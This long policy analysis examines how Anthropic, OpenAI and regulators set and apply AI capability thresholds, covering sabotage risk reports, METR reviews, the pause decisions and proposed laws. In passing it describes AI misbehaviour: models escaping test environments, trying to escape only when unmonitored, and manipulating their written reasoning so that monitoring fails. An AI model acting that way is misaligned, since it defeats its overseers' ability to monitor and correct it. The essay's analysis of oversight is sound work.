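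Anthropic had run a pilot on its models from the summer of 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible", and Anthropic published it with an internal review and one by METR. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered the use of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 inside and outside the company. METR saw redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could check what the public version left out. But it acknowledged that its methods would not have worked against a developer trying to game the review.

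The Opus 4.6 report followed in February 2026. METR (2026) reviewed the original version and a revised one that Anthropic sent on 3 March, and expected the public report to be updated to match the revision. METR found that the evidence was generally presented clearly. It did not rely entirely on what Anthropic supplied, because it had its own measurements of the length of software task that Opus 4.6 could complete and preliminary results from unreleased tests.

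These reports required reviewers to judge whether the risk of sabotage was "very low", rather than whether Opus 4.6 was as good as a junior researcher. The judgement about risk is closer to what people care about, and a reader can examine the argument for it step by step. But the reports have no fixed level of risk at which Anthropic must stop.

### A factor of just under two

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy replaced the AI R&D-4 threshold with one that depends partly on whether AI progress has doubled in speed. The original wording, "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", left some readers unsure what had to double. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities as a whole, not researchers' productivity.

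The difference is large. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double overall progress. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in its assessment of Anthropic.

Overall progress depends on better methods and on more computing power for training. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all of the extra progress. Let *s* be the share of normal progress that comes from better methods. To double the total, those methods must improve faster by a factor of

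1 + 1/*s*

The factor is 3 if *s* is a half and 2.5 if it is two-thirds. These values match Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3, which Cotra widens to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of their product. If only labour speeds up, it must do so 4 to 9 times to make discovery 2 to 3 times faster. Cotra thinks the figure for labour by November 2026 was perhaps 10, because researchers find the easy improvements first and later ones take more work.

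If the threshold had meant doubling researchers' productivity, Opus 4.5 had already reached it, according to reports from Anthropic's heavy users. Under the reading Anthropic confirmed, the model would have had to help them several times as much. That reading fits the original wording better, and Anthropic said the clarification did not significantly change the policy. But outsiders could not be sure which threshold the company was applying until it told them.

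In its second risk report, published on 14 August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence than before because its best task-based tests had become too easy, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products' codebases. Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards. Axios contrasted this with OpenAI's announcement four days later that it had paused some of its training.

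In its public report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the less definite version that METR saw. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

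In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Anthropic had said much the same in private, so the public report was misleading mainly about how confident the company was that it remained below the threshold.

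METR also published a broader assessment that day, based on internal data and interviews with staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the plausible range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times as fast. With a range that wide, an estimate of 1.97 rather than 2.03 is weak evidence that Anthropic was below the threshold.

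Cotra concluded from METR's findings and the policy's text that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The company had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had now met it, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and explicitly not on what it had observed from its current models.

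The policy allows this, since Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" the doubling. If Anthropic met the threshold only because its expectations changed in the autumn, the statement in its August report could have been correct. If progress had already doubled by the summer, as METR considered plausible, Anthropic was late to recognise it. Under the current policy, the main consequence of crossing this threshold is that Anthropic must explain the risk publicly, so any understatement affected what outsiders knew more than which safeguards Anthropic had to use.

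### Self-assessment and withheld evidence

The Michael Dukakis Institute objected that OpenAI set the Critical threshold on a scale it designed itself, and also decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the company could say whether Critical corresponds to any other developer's level. The institute acknowledged that OpenAI had disclosed an unusual amount about Astra, including facts against its own interest. But it did not want public trust to depend on what a company chooses to disclose, and proposed a shared registry of models that have crossed important thresholds, with the evaluations behind each classification.

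Obsolete made a similar complaint when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic judged its own compliance with its policy, and breaking the policy would at most have damaged its reputation.

Companies can also make honest mistakes that outsiders have no way to notice. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had missed, and revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. It deserves credit for the disclosure, but anyone who relied on its account of its safeguards during those months was misinformed.

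When OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, it published no test scores. It referred to "significant advancements" and "strong enough performance", and said experts had also assessed the model. Readers could not tell whether Astra had nearly met the definition of Critical or had done better than expected. OpenAI published some of the evidence 25 days later, when it announced that Astra was Critical.

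OpenAI had good reasons to withhold some of this. Astra had found security flaws that the software's maintainers had not yet fixed, and details could have helped attackers. The evaluations were also only a few days old. But OpenAI could have published the types of target it tested, the number of attempts Astra made and its success rate without describing the flaws.

Anthropic withheld evidence for a different reason. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers progress faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and list what it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that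 researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for giving METR extensive access, but would have preferred fewer redactions and suggested that Congress ask to see the full report. Public models would not have been enough to check the result. Mowshowitz notes that without data on Anthropic's internal models, one could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its usual rate.

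### Thresholds that move

A company that sets its own thresholds can also change them. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including the tests that would show it was getting close to ASL-4. Obsolete pointed out in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without publishing those tests.

Anthropic replied that the promise was outdated because it had revised its policy in October 2024. It had defined ASL-4's capability thresholds in general terms, and changes to the policy required the board's approval. The change was public, in a marked-up document linked from the company's website, but the main list of versions did not mention it explicitly, so someone who remembered the original promise would have had to search for it.

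Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, about a week before it released Opus 4. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it covered, and the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called the change minor. It may have been sensible, since insiders are very hard to stop, but it made the standard easier to meet just before the company had to meet it for the first time.

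In February 2026, OpenAI interpreted its rule on internal safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex as applying only if the model met an autonomy condition. The framework mentions autonomy when explaining the risk but not in the list of required safeguards. Both readings might be reasonable, but OpenAI chose the one that allowed it to proceed with the model.

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. Unless a company records what it changed and why, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has learned from experience or lowered its standards. Anthropic's and OpenAI's change logs partly address this.

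### Who benefits from an undecided finding

A company may also benefit from saying that it cannot rule out a capability. This can give it an excuse to delay a decision, because it has admitted the problem without accepting every duty that a firm finding would bring. Leaving the question open did little harm with Opus 4, which already had the stricter safeguards. It would do more harm if a company used the uncertainty to postpone safeguards, as OpenAI's framework might allow for a model that only appears likely to reach High.

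The statement can also serve as publicity. A company that warns the public that its next model may be able to break into well-defended systems is also telling customers and investors that the model is very capable. OpenAI gave the news about Astra to Axios first, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. The headline of Siddiqui's report on Astra's release described OpenAI as seizing on "rogue AI fears".

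Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models. He told Axios that more of its researchers would otherwise leave, which gives the company another reason to pause. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, also welcomed the pause. To her, it matters whether companies give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not how long they wait.

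A company can have mixed motives and still be right about the danger. The UK AI Security Institute's tests in December make it very unlikely that OpenAI invented the danger from Astra for publicity. OpenAI also held back its largest training run, which a company that only wanted attention would have had little reason to do. But on 7 August readers had neither piece of evidence, only OpenAI's word.

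### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, and the scores indicate how much these documents bind companies. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they published a score, the relevant quotations, their reasoning and suggested improvements.

Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54 per cent, the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion.

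| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance of risk | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risk | 17% | 39% |

The gap is largest for governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. Companies also have the least excuse here, because they can copy arrangements from banks or airlines without waiting for better science. Anthropic scored 75 per cent for having an executive responsible for risk, but the median company scored zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

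The maximum score is lowest for analysis and evaluation, the area that includes setting thresholds. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many also used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major steps such as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks are better suited to improving a company's own practices than to helping others hold it to account.

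The scores also cover only what companies had written, which may differ from what those companies do, and Anthropic has since replaced the policy that ranked first. The researchers acknowledged that scoring required subjective judgement, so their scores share the problem they were studying. But readers who disagree with a score can check the quotation and reasoning behind it, which they could not do with OpenAI's August finding.

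### Why companies keep room for judgement

Test scores give only a lower bound on what a model can do, so a company that followed them mechanically would clear a dangerous model whenever its testers failed to bring out the dangerous capability. Someone has to judge how much more an attacker might get the model to do.

Judgement also lets developers correct for scores that are too high. Astra's score on ExploitBench may have been contaminated. Under a fixed rule, OpenAI's staff would have had to accept or ignore the score, but using judgement, they could look for better evidence.

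Fixed tests also go out of date. Anthropic's first policy specified the tasks for testing whether a model could act autonomously. The company later replaced them with tasks it considered a better measure. It then had to report that it might have broken the policy, which could be read as requiring a formal amendment first. It also reported finishing one round of evaluations three days late because it was improving how it drew out the model's abilities. In both cases, following the rule more strictly might have produced worse tests.

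Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexibility, but also a better process for tracking its own compliance. Better tracking matters because flexibility makes breaches harder to define. Under the first policy, Anthropic could tell that it was three days late, but nobody can say as precisely when an assessment has become too subjective.

Companies can also defend their judgement calls by saying that they erred on the side of caution, but this defence covers only judgements that make a company more careful. It is a good defence of the decisions on Opus 4 and Astra, where the companies added protections before they had proof. The same freedom to make judgement calls also allowed Anthropic to tell the public that its research was not yet twice as fast when it privately thought it might be, and allowed OpenAI to assume without robust tests that a model lacked long-range autonomy.

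A company could limit its own discretion by fixing a score in advance that automatically triggers stricter safeguards. Reviewers could add safeguards, including when they saw a worrying sign that the tests had missed, but they would need outside agreement to remove the ones the score had triggered. This rule would cause more false alarms as the tests became too easy, so the company would need to replace them regularly, each time before it knew how its next model performed.

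### What outside review can settle

An outside reviewer with enough access can address the complaint that companies judge themselves. METR did this for Anthropic in 2026, when it rejected the company's reasoning in one case and questioned its public wording in another. Its reviews also prompted Anthropic to send it changes to both the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and the February risk report.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would begin working on the company's premises. They are to evaluate its models' alignment, as well as its safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI has set out protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. It did not list judging whether a model has reached a capability threshold as part of the assessors' work, so OpenAI alone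 may still make the next decision about whether a model is Critical.

Outside review only partly makes up for withheld evidence. Readers of METR's assessment know that people outside Anthropic examined the withheld data, but they still have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR was uncertain. A second reviewer with the same access would help, because agreement between two independent teams would be stronger evidence than either conclusion alone.

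Review can also come too late. METR published its verdict on Anthropic's July models 113 days after the date it applied to, when Anthropic was about to declare that it had met the threshold. If a finding is supposed to trigger safeguards, the reviewer has to see the evidence before the company decides. The UK AI Security Institute could do so if it tested a model before release.

Publishing evidence would do more to address the suspicion that companies make these announcements for publicity. If OpenAI had released Astra's success rates on 7 August, other experts could have judged whether the rates justified the announcement. Change logs that include the reasons for each change would help people spot weakened commitments, especially if companies also listed which current models each change affected.

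None of this would settle what "many" means, so an outside reviewer would still have to guess whether two systems are enough. OpenAI could choose a number, or a list of test systems, before it evaluates its next model. If it waits until after the evaluation, critics can fairly suspect that it made its choice to fit the results.

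## Competition between companies and the force of law

Outside reviewers can check whether a company has judged its model fairly, but they cannot reduce the commercial cost of acting on the result, which depends largely on what the company's competitors do.

### The cost of pausing alone

A company that pauses pays for idle staff and computers whatever its rivals do. If they carry on, it may also lose customers, investors and researchers to them. In the earlier example of the expected-cost rule, a $100 million pause prevented an expected loss of $1 billion if the model had crossed the threshold, so it was worthwhile when the chance of that exceeded 10 per cent. If the company would also lose $400 million of business to a rival that kept going, the pause would cost it $500 million and the break-even probability would rise to 50 per cent. If both companies paused, neither would lose business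 to the other, and the break-even probability would return to 10 per cent.

Most of the $400 million that the company loses goes to its rival, so that part is not a loss to society. Companies that decide separately may therefore all reject a pause that each would accept if the others also paused.

Pausing alone may also reduce the danger by less than it seems to. If customers move to a rival with weaker safeguards, some of the risk moves with them. Let *d* be the risk that the pause adds elsewhere, as a share of the original risk. The expected benefit is then

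*p* · *q* · (*r* − *d*) · *L*

If the model has crossed the threshold, with *r* at 50 per cent and *d* at 20 per cent, the pause prevents an expected loss of $600 million instead of $1 billion. At its original cost of $100 million, the pause is worthwhile only if *p* exceeds about 17 per cent. If *d* is larger than *r*, the pause makes the world less safe.

### Anthropic drops its commitment

Anthropic's original policy stated that its safety levels implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*) if its safety work fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contained that commitment.

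Anthropic said it had hoped for an industry consensus on risk that had not emerged. It argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

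The executive's remark could be about money or safety, but Anthropic's published reason is about safety. Anthropic is in effect claiming that *d* could be larger than *r*, at least once the long-term effects of falling behind are included. It does not appear to have published an estimate of either. The claim is more plausible for a long pause than a short one, since customers seldom change suppliers over a two-week delay.

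In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, links the company's safety strategy to its market position. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy good safety practices because recruits and customers reward them. He thinks this works better for a leading company, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. This weakens the case against pausing, because a leader that slows down may slow its followers too.

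Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes Chris Painter, METR's policy director, who had seen an early draft of Anthropic's new policy. In his view, Anthropic believed it needed to "shift into triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some no longer believed any AI company's safety promises.

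The personal essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written from inside Anthropic on the day the policy changed, replies that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the essay accepts that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that this was Anthropic's fault. One reader commented that Anthropic employees had given him that impression more than a dozen times and had told him to hold the company to it.

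The reply is a fairly good answer to the charge that Anthropic broke its rules, since the rules allowed for revision. It is a less satisfactory answer to people who relied on what employees told them. It also exposes a weakness in any voluntary commitment of this kind. The pledge was supposed to matter most when pausing became expensive, which is also when a company has the most reason to revise it.

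### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI has kept its rules for High and Critical models, but its Preparedness Framework lets it relax the safeguards if another frontier developer releases a comparable system "without instituting comparable safeguards". The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* lists three conditions: OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and make its own assessment that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk".

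The clause makes some sense for misuse, because OpenAI's refusals prevent little harm if attackers can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model. The clause makes much less sense for the danger that a model will escape or act against its developer's intentions. A rival's badly contained model doesn't make OpenAI's own model safer to run, and a second badly contained model would add to the danger.

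The requirement to stay more protective also sets a low minimum. If a rival's safeguards stopped 20 per cent of attacks and OpenAI's stopped 90 per cent, OpenAI could weaken them to 25 per cent and still meet the requirement. Only its own assessment of the overall risk would prevent this. If every company had such a clause, the least careful developer would in effect set the minimum for all. Anthropic said it feared this outcome if it paused alone.

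The framework requires OpenAI to "rigorously confirm" that a rival has created this situation before it adjusts anything, so doubt favours caution. OpenAI took 25 days to settle what Astra could do, even with full access to the model, and it would have far less access to a competitor's. It does not appear to have used the clause.

### What short pauses can prove

In August 2026 OpenAI alone paused reinforcement learning, which is evidence against the view that competition makes every unilateral pause impossible. But the pause lasted only two weeks, other work continued throughout, and Astra was on sale by mid-September. The Hugging Face incident would also have caused part of the setback without a pause. OpenAI's experience is therefore weak evidence of whether a company could stop for six months while rivals overtook it.

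OpenAI later wrote that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI did not say how large the cost was or whether customers had left.

Anthropic has since provided further evidence against its own argument. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the main reasons were to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones. Nine months after giving up its pledge because of competitors, Anthropic slowed down without waiting for them, and for longer than OpenAI had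 in August.

In the same essay, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His position is consistent if a delay of weeks differs from a halt, but it leaves the company to decide when a delay must become a halt. Freedman, the head of Fathom, told Axios in August that the length of such efforts would depend on market pressures and on how hard it is to verify alignment internally.

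### Limits for every company

If the problem with a pause is that rivals continue, the obvious remedy is for them to pause too. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal published by GovAI, would have all frontier developers pause certain research when tests find sufficiently dangerous capabilities in one company's model. It is unclear whether the proposal would have applied on 7 August, when tests had not found such capabilities but could not rule them out. Competitors are also less likely to accept a costly halt over another company's inconclusive test than over a proven danger.

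A September 2026 letter from the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The companies would negotiate it jointly, and third parties would have to be able to verify it. The letter presented this as a response to the speed of events, not as a substitute for legislation.

OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, written with Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though it credits competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Constantin reports that a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards in place before passing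 each agreed level.

If the law set a limit that developers could cross only after showing that their safeguards were adequate, the burden of proof would be on the developer. If the evidence about the safeguards was inconclusive, the company would have to stay below the limit, and so would its rivals. Version 2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy worked in a similar way, but bound only Anthropic.

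To measure how far a model has got, OpenAI favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the word-piece that actually comes next a probability *p*ᵢ at each of *N* positions, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) · Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Better models have lower scores. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

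A limit based on perplexity would avoid some of the doubt that surrounds capability thresholds, because anyone with the model and an agreed text can calculate the score. Companies would need to keep the text out of their training data and calculate the score over the same units of text. But like training compute, the score does not measure whether a model can break into a hardened system. Two models with equal scores could differ greatly in that ability after their developers trained them on hacking tasks or gave them better tools. It would be easier to tell whether a model had crossed the limit, but there would still be doubt about whether the limit was in the right place.

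OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and that limit may be close. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist had already written that the company's ability to rely on monitoring its models' written reasoning was "progressively diminishing". He gave several causes, including that models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and could do more without writing it down. A developer might well be unable to tell whether its monitoring was still good enough, so someone would have to define what evidence would show that it was.

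The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that did not. These gaps matter because a company that suspects its rivals of cheating faces the same competitive pressure as before. To check compliance, Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, as bank supervisors sometimes have. Amodei also warned that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, even if their motives are good.

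Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. A leading company has less to lose from a rule that slows everyone down, and may gain from one that keeps others behind it. This interest is a reason to have someone else write the rule, but it does not make the rule a bad idea.

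### California makes companies follow their own rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it responds to the results. A developer is large if it has more than $500 million in annual revenue and trains models using more than a certain amount of computation.

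SB 53 does not specify what a company must do when an assessment is inconclusive. It leaves that to the company's framework, so if the framework has no rule for such cases, SB 53 imposes no duty in them. The law can stop a company from quietly ignoring its own rules, but the company can still change or withdraw them, provided it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

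The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that announced it had ruled out a capability when its own reviewers were undecided might violate this rule. The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. That is 1 per cent of the $100 million that the pause in the example would cost, so the fine alone would be unlikely to persuade a company to pause.

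Whether a commitment is legally binding also depends on which document the law covers. OpenAI names its Frontier Governance Framework as the one California requires. The clause on halting development of a Critical model is in its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. OpenAI could argue that breaching the clause would break a voluntary promise and not the law, although the governance framework states that the two documents together set out the company's practices.

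The governance framework lets OpenAI approve a model for continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable after allowing for safety margins. OpenAI must record why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could undermine that judgement. The framework also covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, down to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

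### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 concerned OpenAI's precautionary High designation of GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law when it released the model. The group argued that the designation required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour, including during internal use, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

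OpenAI relied on its narrower reading of the rule, which exempted models without long-range autonomy, and said it was confident it had complied with the law. No ruling or penalty appears to have become public, so the clause's meaning remains unsettled.

The complaint raises a problem that a court or regulator may eventually have to resolve. If a precautionary label carries all the legal duties of a confirmed finding, companies will have a reason not to apply it until they are sure. If it carries none, a company can take credit for caution while omitting the expensive safeguards. A framework could avoid both problems by listing in advance which duties apply when a developer has neither ruled out nor confirmed a dangerous capability.

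### Europe asks whether the risk is acceptable

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than SB 53 when the evidence is inconclusive. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission can fine companies that breach the Act up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover. OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to meet the code.

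A signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If it has not determined this, or foresees that it soon won't be able to, it must first take measures to make the risks acceptable, such as adding safeguards or keeping the model off the market. An inconclusive assessment is therefore not enough to proceed.

The code also requires a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in the assessment. Its examples include tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability and improvements in ability after testing. OpenAI's example of such a margin is its past practice of treating models as having crossed a threshold when it was undecided whether they had. If OpenAI departed from that practice, the code would require another margin.

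Instead of ruling a capability out, a developer can concede that the model may be dangerous and argue that its safeguards keep the risk acceptable, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The developer also proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so how strict the code is depends largely on whether the Commission challenges weak criteria.

Under the code, companies that use risk tiers should include at least one that the model has not reached. The highest of OpenAI's three tiers for cyberattacks has the same definition as Critical, which Astra met on 1 September. Unless OpenAI has added a fourth tier, it has no higher one against which to judge the next model.

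### What Congress might change

The leading companies now say they want binding rules. Pachocki wrote that frameworks such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's should become "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", enforced by auditors, government agencies or international bodies. Three days later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national regulation based on capability and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He acknowledged that frontier developers "largely set their own rules" for frontier risks, and wanted the requirements to cover only the handful of companies with the most capable systems.

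For now, federal review before release is voluntary. In August the Trump administration briefed some companies on a review process, but Axios reported that the companies still did not know how long a review would take or what would count as a sufficient national risk. LawAI, a legal research organisation, argued that if this arrangement continues, officials might act against a company without due process, using powers never designed for frontier AI, and that Congress should fix this soon.

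It made that argument in a commentary on the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill negotiated by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that overrode state AI laws. None of the three main proposals before Congress in early December would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. They differ in what a developer needs before it can release a model.

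| Proposal | Main difference | Likely result when the evidence is undecided |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan, revised) | No binding federal safety standards | The developer can release the model unless the government blocks it |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model | The model stays unreleased until the regulator is satisfied |
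| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators work inside companies, and developers are liable for a model's unintended actions against third parties | The developer can release the model unless the government blocks it, but pays if it causes such harm |

The MONITOR Act would change the burden of proof most. A regulator that can only block a model has to find a reason to do so, and may have little time. If the developer needs approval, the developer has to supply the evidence, and delay harms the company instead of the public. How strict either system would be depends on the standard of proof. A regulator might approve a model because tests had found no danger, or it might require evidence that there was none.

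Liability makes the developer bear more of *L*, the loss if the harm occurs. A company that expected to pay for the damage would have a reason to pause at a lower *p*, without anyone ordering it to. But no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost several times its value, so liability gives too little incentive to prevent the worst cases.

Requiring approval before release would also have missed the main danger in August, when OpenAI was running Astra on its own machines and had not set a release date. Evaluators inside the company could have seen that danger. Reporting rules might help too. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have required a report to the federal government within 72 hours of a model escaping its test environment. The commentary also noted that fewer reports could mean that models had stopped trying to escape, or that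 they had learned to try only when they were not being monitored.

Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act most directly addresses the disadvantage a company faces if it pauses alone, because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. A company under such a limit would not lose ground to American rivals, although foreign developers could still continue. But most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, whereas OpenAI went from doubting Astra to selling it in about five weeks.
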